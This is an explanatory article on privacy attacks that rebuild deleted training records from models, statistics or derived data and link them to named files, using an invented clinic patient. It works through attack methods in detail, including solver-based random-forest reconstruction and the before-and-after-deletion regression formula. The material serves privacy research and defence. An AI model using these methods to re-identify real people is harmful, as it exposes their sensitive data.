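# Reconstructing deleted training records from a trained model and public data: linkage attacks and their limits

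## What is left when training records are deleted

In a linkage attack on deleted training records, an attacker tries to rebuild a person's record from what an organisation kept after erasing the data, such as a trained model, published statistics or a cleaned copy of the data. The attacker then tries to identify the person by matching the rebuilt record to a file that includes names, such as a voter roll or a list of arrests.

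The attack is possible because deleting data does not delete what was computed from it. An employer who averages ten salaries and then shreds the payslips still has the average. A machine-learning model is a much more elaborate summary, a set of numbers called parameters that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's predictions fit the training records. Deleting the records does not change the parameters. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that a model's predictions may still carry information about a person after the company has deleted that person's data. This matters legally in the EU, where the data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a qualified right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal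 data can stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous.

Deleting a training record does not change the models already trained on it, and there can be many. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gives the example of the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million participants, on which researchers have trained thousands of models. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) describes two remedies. The organisation can retrain the model on an amended dataset, which is slow and costly for a large model, or it can alter the finished model. Computer scientists call both approaches unlearning, and they call training from scratch without the record exact retraining.

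*Algorithms that Remember* also argues that withdrawing one person's data would usually do little to the patterns a model has learned. If so, there should be little of any one record to recover. This is reasonable for a model that has learned general patterns from many similar people, but not for one that is closely fitted to individual records. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### An invented patient

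Mina Calloway does not exist, and neither does the clinic in Harlow County that treats her. The clinic takes names off its records, trains a model on them to predict which patients will need a hospital stay, and later gets a request from Mina to delete her data. Her row looks like this:

| Field | Value | Could an outsider know it already? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 14 March 1979 | Yes |
| Sex | Female | Yes |
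| ZIP code | 00417 | Yes |
| Census block | 2031 | Yes, from her address |
| Race | Asian | Perhaps |
| Diagnosis | Epilepsy | No |
| Nurse's note | Gave up driving in June; her sister brings her in from the bakery | No |

The first four fields are quasi-identifiers, attributes that identify no one on their own but may single someone out in combination, as birth date, sex and ZIP code often do. Once the clinic erases the row, it is a deleted record.

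### Three situations after a deletion

In the simplest case, a clinic erases Mina's row and keeps the model trained on it. The attacker then has one model to study and nothing to compare it with. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates dataset risk, the chance that someone breaks into the stored records, from model risk, which is whatever the trained model exposes on top of that. Erasing the row ends the dataset risk but not the model risk. Even the dataset risk can last for months after a deletion request. Most unlearning methods need the records they are meant to remove, so organisations tend to keep the records and process requests in batches.

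A more careful clinic retrains the model without Mina, but this can expose her more, because anyone who has seen both the old and new versions knows that she accounts for the difference. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, a sum. If the clinic publishes a total of 4,812 patient visits, deletes Mina's records, and then publishes a total of 4,795, anyone can subtract to find that Mina made 17 visits. Extracting a record by comparing two models is harder than subtracting totals, but *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect recovery of deleted records from linear regression, a very simple kind of model.

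The way an organisation deletes data can also reveal something about what was deleted. In *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) imagine a staff database where team and job title predict salary, but only in the higher pay bands. When an employee asks the company to delete a salary, the system also blanks the team and title so that nobody can infer it, but the extra blanks suggest that the salary was high.

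In the remaining case the original rows are gone, and there may never have been a model, but a derived dataset survives. It can be a table of counts, a copy with the names and some details removed, or synthetic data, meaning artificial rows that a program generates to resemble the real ones. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 supervisory authorities gathered answers from 764 organisations. The organisations commonly anonymised data instead of deleting it, often to keep something for statistics, but several authorities found some that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. Half of the authorities also raised concerns about personal data in back-ups. The regulators chose which organisations to ask, so the survey doesn't measure how common anonymising instead of deleting is elsewhere.

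One organisation can be in all three positions at once. The distinction matters because the attacker's method depends on the material available. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) sort the known attacks by whether the attacker holds a trained model, published statistics or a table of individual rows in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a term security researchers use for surveys of a field).

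### Two stages: reconstruction, then linkage

Reconstruction means recovering the values of a record, with or without knowing whose it is. The attacker needs one of the leftovers above and must know which fields the records had. The attacker usually also needs auxiliary data, meaning information from elsewhere, such as a sample of similar people. The result is a row without a name, such as "female, born 14 March 1979, ZIP code 00417, epilepsy". Some of its values may be wrong, and the attacker may have no way to tell which.

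Linkage means matching a record in one file to a record in another that the attacker believes describes the same person. It requires a file with names and at least a few fields in common with the rebuilt row. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) rebuilt individual rows from published tables and matched them to a named file on census block, sex and age. They then copied the race and ethnicity from each rebuilt row onto the named person. They call the result a putative re-identification, meaning an unconfirmed claim about that person. They checked these claims against people's actual census answers, which the Census Bureau holds and an outsider does not. An outside attacker would have to estimate the success rate some other way, for instance with a small survey.

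An attacker can link a record to the wrong person even when the rebuilt row is perfect. In *SoK*, a survey that classifies 94 attacks on datasets, Powar and Beresford (2023) judge a linkage by how many people the assembled facts could describe and how confident the attacker can be that all of them describe the same person. Both depend on who is in the files. They discuss the best-known case, Latanya Sweeney's 1997 matching of a Massachusetts governor's hospital record to a voter list, and Daniel Barth-Jones's later objection to drawing general lessons from it. Barth-Jones called the assumption that such a list is complete the myth of the perfect population register. Not every resident registers to vote, so the only voter who fits a record need not be the only resident who fits. If Mina never registered but another woman in ZIP code 00417 born on 14 March 1979 did, the attacker would find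 only the other woman on the voter list and wrongly attribute Mina's epilepsy to her.

Powar and Beresford answer that the objection has weakened since 1997, because many overlapping commercial files can now stand in for one perfect register. That seems right about coverage, but better coverage does not help an attacker whose reconstructed birth date is off by a day.

### Four kinds of privacy attack

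Researchers use several names for attacks on training data, and the names are easy to confuse.

In membership inference, the attacker already has Mina's full record and wants to know whether the clinic trained the model on it. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm, because if the model was trained only on epilepsy patients, a yes reveals Mina's diagnosis.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, say Mina's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and guesses a missing part, such as her diagnosis. Reconstruction in the strict sense can start without a target and produces a whole row. Re-identification is a linkage that attaches the right name to a nameless row. Attaching the wrong name is a failed linkage, but it can still harm the person named. Usage varies: Golob and colleagues use "reconstruction" for filling in hidden attributes from known ones, which is attribute inference as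 defined here.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of reconstruction attacks on machine-learning models, describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and must decide whether it was in the training data. Reconstruction is harder because the attacker has only the model and must find the record among everything it might have been. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) connects the two by proving that a sufficiently accurate membership test yields a reconstruction attack, in which the attacker runs the test on each record in a set of candidates.

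How practical that is depends on the list and on the test. A hundred years of birth dates, two sexes and fifty possible diagnoses make about 3.65 million candidate rows for one ZIP code, few enough for a computer to test. But a test that wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand would pass about 3,650 false rows along with Mina's. It would also be impossible to list every sentence a nurse might have written in the note.

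People at risk from one kind of attack may not be the ones at risk from another. Golob and colleagues ran a distance-based membership test and an attribute-guessing attack on synthetic data from a diffusion model, which generates rows by removing noise step by step. For 3,269 of 10,000 training records, one attack ranked the record in the more exposed half and the other in the less exposed half. The membership test tended to work on ordinary people whose rows the generator had nearly copied, while the attribute-guessing attack tended to work on unusual people whom the generator had modelled without copying.

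### Access to parameters and access to outputs

An attacker who has the model's file can read every parameter and run the model privately as often as needed. Security researchers call this white-box access, and anyone who downloads an openly released model has it. An attacker with output access, or black-box access, can only send inputs and see the outputs. An output may be a bare answer ("no hospital stay") or may include the model's confidence, which is often more useful to the attacker. For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires that the likelihood of extracting training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries both be insignificant.

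Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much this difference matters. They compared methods that used a model trained on Texas hospital records with one that learned from a sample of similar people without using the model. For each method, they counted how many of the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic actually were.

| Size of the attacker's sample | No model | Outputs only | Parameters |
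|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 people | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 people | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Access to the model's parameters doubled the attacker's hit rate when the attacker had a small sample of the population, but it hardly mattered when the sample was large. Much of what the attacker gained from the parameters was therefore knowledge of the population that a good sample could also have provided.

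### The baseline guess

That result raises a problem for the whole subject, because an attacker can be right about Mina without having learned anything from her record. An attack succeeds only to the extent that it does better than the baseline guess, which is the best guess someone could make about a person without the model or dataset under attack.

Suppose 18 of the 20 residents on Mina's block are white, one is Black, and Mina is Asian. Someone guesses that her neighbour Paul is white because nearly everyone there is, and the guess is correct. Without Paul's record, 17 of the other 19 residents are white, so the guess would be the same and still correct. The correct guess therefore revealed nothing about Paul's deleted record.

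Guessing the block's most common race gives the wrong answer for Mina, its only Asian resident. If a published table shows one Asian woman of her age on the block, that entry can only have come from her own answers. Abowd and colleagues concentrate on people like her, who differ in race from everyone else on their block. The guess is always wrong for them, so a correct answer has to come from their own data.

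Attacks look much stronger than they are when they aren't compared with guesses made without the model. In one test by Jayaraman and Evans, the best attack that used only the model's outputs guessed people's race correctly 83 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common race was right 78 per cent of the time, and statistical prediction without the model was right 82 per cent of the time, so using the model added one percentage point.

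Two baselines are common. The first is a guess made without the model, as above. The second, used by Golob and colleagues, is the same attack run on people from the same population who were never in the training data, so that only the gap between the two groups counts. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same idea to deletion, arguing that a reasonable aim is to leave an observer able to work out only what they could have before the organisation stored the value.

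An accurate baseline guess, made without a person's record, can still hurt them. Jayaraman and Evans argue that a model should be considered a privacy risk if it makes guesses about people more accurate, whether or not those people were in the training data. But deleting a person's record does not prevent guesses that can be made without it, so this harm is a separate issue from deletion.

An attack on deleted records should be judged by how often reconstruction and linkage together name the right person, and how much more often than a baseline guess would. If three women on the voter roll fit a rebuilt row, for example, picking one at random is right a third of the time. The evaluation should report both precision, the share of claimed matches that are right, and recall, the share of possible matches that the attacker found. If the clinic deletes 100 records and an attacker names 20 people,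 15 of them correctly, precision is 75 per cent and recall is 15 per cent. An attack with low recall can still be serious for the few people it names correctly, especially if the attacker can tell which names are correct.

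## What a single trained model reveals about its records

Suppose the clinic has erased Mina's row and kept one model. How much of the row an attacker can rebuild depends mostly on the kind of model, because some kinds store training records unchanged and others store only a few summary numbers.

### Models that contain their records

A nearest-neighbour model predicts whether a new patient will need a hospital stay by finding the most similar past patients and using their outcomes, so its file contains the whole training table. If a clinic deletes a patient's row from its database but keeps using the model, the row is still in the model file.

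A support vector machine stores fewer records. It separates two groups, such as patients who needed a hospital stay and patients who did not, with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the records nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. If the model compares records through a similarity function, called a kernel, its file contains the support vectors in full and no other records, so Mina's row would be there only if she was a borderline case. An attacker may not need the file. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) recovers training data from a kernel model's outputs alone, though its tests used small sets of pictures, not patient records.

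### Random forests

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each series ends at a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common outcome among the training patients who reached it. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, which differ because each question is chosen from a random selection of fields. The widely used software library scikit-learn also saves how many training patients with each outcome reached every question and leaf, and the attacker works from those counts.

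Suppose a forest of decision trees is trained on four patients. One tree shows that the only patient with epilepsy needed a hospital stay and the other three did not. Another shows that the only woman needed a hospital stay and the three men did not. Neither tree connects sex with epilepsy, but only one patient needed a stay, so the woman must be the one with epilepsy.

Nobody could reconstruct the records of a hundred patients from a hundred trees by hand. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The unknowns are every field of every patient and the leaf each patient reached in each tree. The patients in each leaf must match its counts, and each patient's fields must fit the answers on the path to each leaf that patient reached.

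The experiments used samples of 100 records from three datasets, covering Florida criminal defendants, US census respondents and credit-card customers. When every tree used every record and could grow to full depth, the solver recovered every field of every record. It also recovered all the records of 1,500 defendants, in about two hours on average. The attack succeeded even though the forest trained on those 1,500 people was right only 65 per cent of the time on new people.

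Most forests get some accidental protection from bagging, which trains each tree on a random draw from the records, so one patient may appear twice and another not at all. The attacker then does not know how often each tree counted each patient, and recovery stalled at around 90 to 95 per cent of the data however many trees there were. When the researchers supplied those counts, recovery came much closer to complete.

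The 90 to 95 per cent figure was compared with the results of an attacker who guesses fields at random, and someone with a sample of similar people would guess better. At that accuracy, a row of 20 yes-or-no fields would also have one or two wrong values on average, which could be enough to spoil a match to a voter file.

The rebuilt rows are also coarse. The researchers had reduced each record to between 15 and 22 yes-or-no fields, and for a number such as age the trees show only a range. A forest that splits patients at ages 40 and 50 can place Mina in her forties, but it cannot reveal her birth date, 14 March 1979. If an attacker already knows some fields for everyone in the table, the solver recovers the remaining fields more accurately. Knowing some people's complete rows did little to help recover the others. Adding noise to the counts makes the attack harder because, as *Trustworthy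 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, the solver must also work out the noise.

### Overfitted neural networks

A neural network stores only parameters, not rows or counts. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) found a case where some of the training records can still be reconstructed from the parameters. They trained small networks on 500 pictures each to tell animals from vehicles, or odd from even handwritten digits. Training ran for a million passes over the pictures, long after the networks classified all of them correctly.

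By an earlier theorem, training that continues past that point pushes the parameters towards the boundary with the widest gap, much as in a support vector machine. Once there, the parameters satisfy this equation:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

θ is the full list of parameters, xᵢ is a training picture and yᵢ is its class, written as +1 or −1. ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) describes how the network's output for that picture would change if each parameter changed slightly. The weight λᵢ is zero unless the picture lies at the edge of the gap. The attacker knows θ and can calculate ∇Φ for any picture, so the unknowns are the pictures and their weights. The attack starts from random noise and adjusts both until the two sides of the equation nearly agree.

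The attack recovered dozens of training pictures, which were recognisable but slightly noisy. It cannot recover pictures away from the edge, because they do not affect the equation, and recovery got worse as the training set grew.

An outside attacker would also have trouble telling which reconstructions were accurate. Each attack ran 100 times with 1,000 candidate pictures, and many candidates ended as noise. The researchers found the good ones by comparing all of them with the real training pictures, which an attacker does not have. The equation may also have more than one solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) defines the whole family of datasets that satisfy it, and the true training set is only one of them.

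Later work has extended the attack to more than two classes and to networks adapted from existing ones, but *ImpMIA* (2025) says all these attacks are limited to simple networks and at most a few thousand examples. Haim and colleagues left tables and text to future research, so their result is weak evidence about a table row like Mina's.

### Why a small model cannot hold everyone

The attack on pictures works in large part because there are more equations than unknowns. Each network parameter supplies one equation, and each number in a picture is one unknown. The animal-and-vehicle network had about 4.07 million parameters, while 500 pictures of 3,072 numbers each contain about 1.54 million numbers.

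The clinic's model may instead have far fewer parameters than its table has values. Suppose the clinic fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of a patient's fields into a probability, to ten fields from 10,000 patients. The model has 11 parameters, one for each field and a constant, while the table has 100,000 values. Eleven equations cannot determine 100,000 unknowns, so a vast number of different tables would have produced the same model. An attacker who has only the model cannot tell which table was real.

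The same reasoning applies to large models, but their capacity is harder to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so anything a model got right had to come from memory. GPT-type models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across several studies. At 3.6 bits, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could hold about 2.7 gigabytes. It was trained on the Pile, a text collection of about 800 gigabytes. Text compresses well, but the compressed Pile would still be far larger than 2.7 gigabytes.

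Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until they reach capacity, then memorise individual items less as they begin to learn general patterns. This suggests a lower risk for the average record, but it does not protect any particular person, because a model with very little capacity can still use it to memorise one record.

### A model that keeps one person

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) analyses a threshold learner, a model consisting of a single cut-off. Suppose the clinic predicts a hospital stay for anyone whose blood test is at or above the lowest reading among past patients who needed one. If that lowest reading was Mina's 61, the entire model is the number 61. The model reveals her reading exactly. About the other patients, it reveals only that none who needed a stay had a lower reading.

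Now Mina asks the clinic to delete her data. The correct new cut-off is the next-lowest reading, which might be 62 or 90, and the old model does not contain it. If the clinic has already erased everyone's records, it cannot update the model correctly. Radić and colleagues call this task forget-only unlearning because the procedure receives only the trained model and the records to forget.

With n records drawn from a range of N possible readings, the ordinary cut-off carries log(N/n) bits of information about the data. A model that can handle any request to delete up to m records, where m is at most half of n, must carry on the order of m × log(N/n) bits. For 1,000 patients and just over a million possible readings, the ordinary model carries 10 bits, while a model that supports up to 100 deletions must carry at least 1,000 if the updated cut-off has to be exactly right.

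The same gap exists for other kinds of model. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, it is possible to construct datasets on which every fitted coefficient is zero. The model then carries no information about which of these datasets produced it, yet supporting the deletion of even one record requires storage that grows in proportion to the number of records. For one standard type of support vector machine, no useful forget-only method can meet a fixed guarantee across all datasets, even when only one person asks for deletion.

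An organisation that wants to erase its data and keep its model faces a tradeoff. A model that has discarded most of the information about its training records is hard to attack, but the organisation cannot correct it later without the data. A model designed to handle deletions without the data must store more about everyone in the training set. The bounds on this stored information come from datasets chosen to make unlearning difficult, and the paper leaves open what they would be for modern neural networks. An attacker may also be unable to extract everything the model stores.

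### An attacker who knows everyone else

The parameter count no longer protects Mina if the attacker already has the other patients' records. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the model's parameters, the training procedure and every training record except one. For linear and logistic regression, this attacker can compute the missing record exactly with a formula.

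The formula works because training a logistic regression stops at the point where the model's errors balance. The error on each patient is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for a hospital stay, 0 for none). These errors add up to zero over all the patients, and they still do if you multiply each one by the patient's age or any other field.

Suppose the errors of the 9,999 known patients add up to 0.25, and their errors multiplied by age add up to 11.75. Mina's figures must cancel these totals, so her error is −0.25 and her error multiplied by her age is −11.75. Dividing the second figure by the first gives her age, 47. Her error is negative, so she needed a hospital stay. Her other fields can be recovered the same way. Eleven parameters are enough because only ten fields and one outcome are unknown. This works whether or not the model overfits.

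Neural networks have no such formula. Balle and colleagues' attacker instead trains thousands of imitation models, each on the known records plus one stand-in record. The attacker then trains another network to reconstruct the stand-in from a model's parameters, and applies it to the real model. On small colour pictures, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0049, against 0.0291 for the closest picture the attacker already had. When the attacker did not know the model's random starting parameters, the error rose to 0.0931, which was worse than using that closest picture. An attacker would know the starting parameters if the clinic had adapted a public model.

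Balle and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic. They chose it because a defence that stops someone who knows 9,999 of 10,000 patients also stops anyone who knows fewer, and because differential privacy assumes the same attacker. The attack therefore shows that the information is in the parameters, but it is weak evidence of what a stranger with a voter file could recover. An attacker could more plausibly reach a similar position by seeing the model before and after a deletion.

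### Personal text in language models

A language model's training records are texts, such as the nurse's note about Mina. In the usual attack, the attacker enters the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. This requires access only to the model's outputs.

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent extraction rates for personal details in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (personally identifiable information). They took web pages from the Pile that contained an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and gave each model the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) just before that detail. They counted a success only when the model produced the detail exactly. The table gives the success rates for four of their seven models.

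| Model | Email addresses (4,695) | Phone numbers (3,000) | Twitter handles (9,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 15.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.4% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo trained on the Pile. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not said whether they used these pages.

One phone number in six is a high rate, but the attacker needs the exact words that came before the number. When the researchers reworded the prompts in English, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. Faithful translation caused a smaller drop in the multilingual models. With prompts in French, Italian, Spanish or German, Qwen2.5 7B still produced 59 to 69 per cent as many email addresses as it had in English. A privacy check only in English could therefore miss much of this leakage.

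Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that much of this is memory. If a prompt mentions Jonas Reyes and the missing address is his first and last name at a popular mail provider, a model can guess it without having seen it. They tested mGPT, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages, prompting it with the 100 tokens before each detail. It produced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers.

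They then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt, using the longest string of characters the two shared. The overlap averaged 90 per cent of the address for email addresses the model got right and 50 per cent for those it got wrong. When the overlap was below 50 per cent, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. The model could also produce addresses from texts outside its training data when the prompt contained enough of the address.

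Nazare and colleagues counted every exact match, so some of their successes are probably guesses of this kind. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of them, because most disappeared when they reworded the prompts. The reworded prompts kept the general meaning and introduced the same people and organisations, so guessing from names should have remained about as easy. The two studies also used different models, training texts and prompt lengths, so neither rate applies directly to the other study's models.

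Long passages are better evidence of memorisation because a model is very unlikely to reproduce one by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts a passage as extracted only if it is long enough and close enough to the original that memorisation is by far the most likely explanation. Using a similar word-for-word test, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 had memorised most of several books but little of others.

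Rarity may protect a nurse's note less than expected if a clinic fine-tunes a language model on its own notes, even though a note that appears once in training data should be safer than a famous book that appears many times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared how often personal details appeared in fine-tuning data with how often an attack recovered them from a small Llama model, and found that frequency was a poor predictor of recovery.

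### Model inversion and the imputation objection

Luo and colleagues' complaint has a precedent in research on much simpler models. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's age, weight, medical history and genes. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and basic details can use the model to infer the patient's genes. This kind of attack, which uses a model's known output to infer an unknown input, is called model inversion.

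Suppose Paul takes 22 milligrams of a drug a week, and 30 per cent of people carry a gene variant that calls for a low dose. An attacker enters Paul's details into the model twice, and it recommends 21 milligrams with the variant and 35 without it. If the model is off by about 1 milligram for 20 per cent of patients and by about 13 for 2 per cent, the attacker calculates 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 for having the variant and 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014 for not having it. The chance that Paul has the variant rises from 30 per cent to 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.014), or about 81 per cent.

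This calculation doesn't require Paul to have been in the training data. Patients on low doses tend to carry the variant, and the model would be almost the same without him. Jayaraman and Evans argue that attacks of this type mostly do imputation, the routine statistical task of filling in missing values from population patterns. One later attack, which had outperformed Fredrikson's, correctly guessed the sex of patients in Texas hospital records 59 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common sex was right 62 per cent of the time, and imputation without the model was right 66 per cent of the time.

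One attack on a model's parameters uses the ten neurons (the network's small computing units) whose activity is most closely tied to the sensitive value. It roughly doubled the hit rate for an attacker with a small sample. But the risk was about the same for people inside and outside the training data, and removing the most vulnerable records before training did not reduce it.

Separating the two effects requires comparing the attack with a guess made without the model and with the same attack on people outside the training data, using the same auxiliary data each time. Suppose imputation, the guess without the model, finds 60 per cent of diagnoses, while the attack finds 70 per cent for people outside the training data and 73 per cent for people in it. The model then adds 10 points by revealing population patterns, and being in the training data adds 3. The most direct test for Mina alone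 is to retrain the model without her record, several times if training is random, and see whether the attack on her becomes less accurate. In this example, erasing her record and retraining could remove at most the 3 points. The other 10 would remain as long as the clinic kept any model trained on similar patients.

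## Comparing a model before and after a deletion

If the clinic retrains its model without Mina Calloway's record, anyone who kept the old model can compare the two, and her record accounts for the whole difference. A deletion request can therefore make a record recoverable even if the original model was simple enough to keep it safe.

A logistic regression on ten fields has 11 parameters, too few to determine the rows of 10,000 patients. But an attacker who also sees how each parameter changed after Mina's record was deleted may be able to work out her ten fields and her outcome.

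### Recovering a row from linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as nights in hospital, by multiplying each field by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant called the intercept. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* works out how removing one person's record changes the weights, then reverses the calculation to reconstruct the record from that change.

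Let x be the deleted person's row, with a 1 added at the end for the intercept, and let y be the person's outcome. β⁺ and β⁻ are the lists of parameters before and after the deletion. C is a table with one row and one column for each field. Each cell multiplies two fields, such as age and weight, for each patient in the original data and adds up the results. The intercept counts as a field that always equals 1, so its cells hold plain totals, such as the sum of everyone's ages or the number of patients.

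Training finds the parameters with the smallest total squared error. Those parameters always satisfy this equation, where b lists, for each field, the sum of that field times the outcome over all patients:

Cβ⁺ = b

Deleting one person takes that person's products out of both C and b. The table of the person's own products is xxᵀ, so the new parameters satisfy:

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − yx

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives the attack:

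C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

The term xᵀβ⁻ is the new model's prediction for the deleted person, so the bracket is a single number, the prediction's error. The right-hand side is the deleted row multiplied by this unknown number. Since the row ends in 1, the last entry of the right-hand side is the error itself. Dividing the right-hand side by the error gives x, and adding the error to the new model's prediction gives y. The attack fails only if the new model predicts the deleted person's outcome exactly, because then the deletion changes nothing.

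Suppose a clinic uses a linear model to predict nights in hospital from previous admissions. Three patients had 1, 2 and 3 admissions and stayed 1, 2 and 3 nights. A fourth had 4 admissions and stayed 8 nights, and later asks the clinic to delete the record. The model trained on all four records has a slope of 2.2 and an intercept of −2. The model retrained without the fourth has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the deletion lowers the slope by 1.2 and raises the intercept by 2.

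The sum of the squared admissions is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30, the sum of the admissions is 10, and there are 4 patients. Multiplying C by the change gives:

30 × 1.2 + 10 × (−2) = 16

10 × 1.2 + 4 × (−2) = 4

Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4 admissions. The new model predicts 4 nights for someone with 4 admissions. This prediction is 4 nights too low, so the patient stayed 8 nights, and the attack has recovered the whole record.

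### Public data in place of the private table

A real attacker would not have C, because it is computed from the private records. But each cell of C, divided by the number of patients, is an average, such as the average of age times weight, and another sample from the same population should have similar averages. With ten fields and an intercept, the attacker has only 66 different averages to estimate and doesn't need to know anything about individual patients.

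The attack needs a good estimate of C, though. Suppose the attacker in the example knows the two models but has to estimate C from four other people, who had 1, 2, 3 and 5 admissions. The sum of squares is now 39 and the sum is 11, so the multiplication gives 24.8 and 5.2 instead of 16 and 4. The attack returns about 4.8 admissions, which the attacker would round to 5, and about 10 nights instead of 8.

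Four people is a very small sample, and a larger one would give more stable averages. More data would not help if the sample came from a different population, such as the patients of a children's hospital. The sample's size cancels out in the division that recovers x, but to recover y the attacker needs the number of training records to scale the estimate correctly.

### How well the regression attack worked

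The researchers tested the attack on income data for New York, California and Texas from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. They split each state's data in two, trained the model on one part and gave the attacker the other as public data. For each training record, they then retrained the model without it and tried to reconstruct it.

They retrained fully each time, so the attack does not exploit a sloppy deletion. It works because the deletion was done properly.

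For ridge regression, recovery was nearly perfect in all three states, even though the attacker ignored the ridge penalty and estimated C from the public part. The models explained only 28 to 31 per cent of the variation in income, so they had not memorised their data. A strong membership inference test on the ridge models, using 64 imitation models for comparison, did little better than guessing. An attacker with both the old and new models could reconstruct the row of an unknown person, even though an attacker with only the old model could hardly tell whether a known person was in the training data.

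The attack did much better than two simpler baseline guesses. The first was the average of the public records, and the second was the public record for which the two models' predictions differed most.

Logistic regression and support vector machines have no exact formula for the effect of a deletion, so the researchers approximated it with Newton's method, which treats the error near the old parameters as a smooth bowl and calculates where its lowest point moves when one record is removed. For logistic regression, the table C must weight each public person by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the old model assigns to them, so people whose predicted outcome is less certain count for more. The attacker then divides by the intercept entry as before.

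Recovery was weaker for these models, but it still beat the baselines on the original survey fields, and the attack reconstructed many of the deleted rows closely. When the researchers first passed the fields through a fixed set of random transformations, which lets a simple model fit curved patterns, the attack on support vector machines did only about as well as picking the person in the public data whose prediction changed most.

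The same method works on pictures. The researchers trained simple models on handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs. Some of the models used 4,096 random transformations of each picture. For these, the attack first recovers the deleted picture's 4,096 transformed values, then searches for a picture that would produce them. The attack's reconstructions were closer to the deleted pictures than the baselines were in every setting, and the gap was largest for the colour photographs. The models classified only 40 to 50 per cent of those photographs correctly, so deleting a record can expose it even when the model is inaccurate.

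This setting is more common than it sounds. For example, a clinic that trains only the final layer of a large pretrained network on its own patients' data has built a simple model on top of a fixed transformation. If the clinic downloaded the network, an attacker may be able to download it too.

The scores are harder to interpret for linkage because they are cosine similarities, which equal 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and can stay close to 1 despite small errors. A patient aged 47 who works 40 hours a week and a rebuilt patient aged 44 who works 40 hours have a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Matching the rebuilt row to a voter file by age would fail, so a near-perfect score does not guarantee that every field is right.

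### Attacks that use only the outputs

The regression attack needs the parameters of both models. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, studied attackers who can only query a model before and after a deletion. They also fully retrained their models in their tests.

One simple attack is a version of membership inference. The attacker has two records that were both in the training data and has to work out which one the organisation deleted. The attacker runs both records through the models from before and after the deletion and picks the one whose error grew more. Training keeps the error low on the records it uses, so the error should rise on the deleted record.

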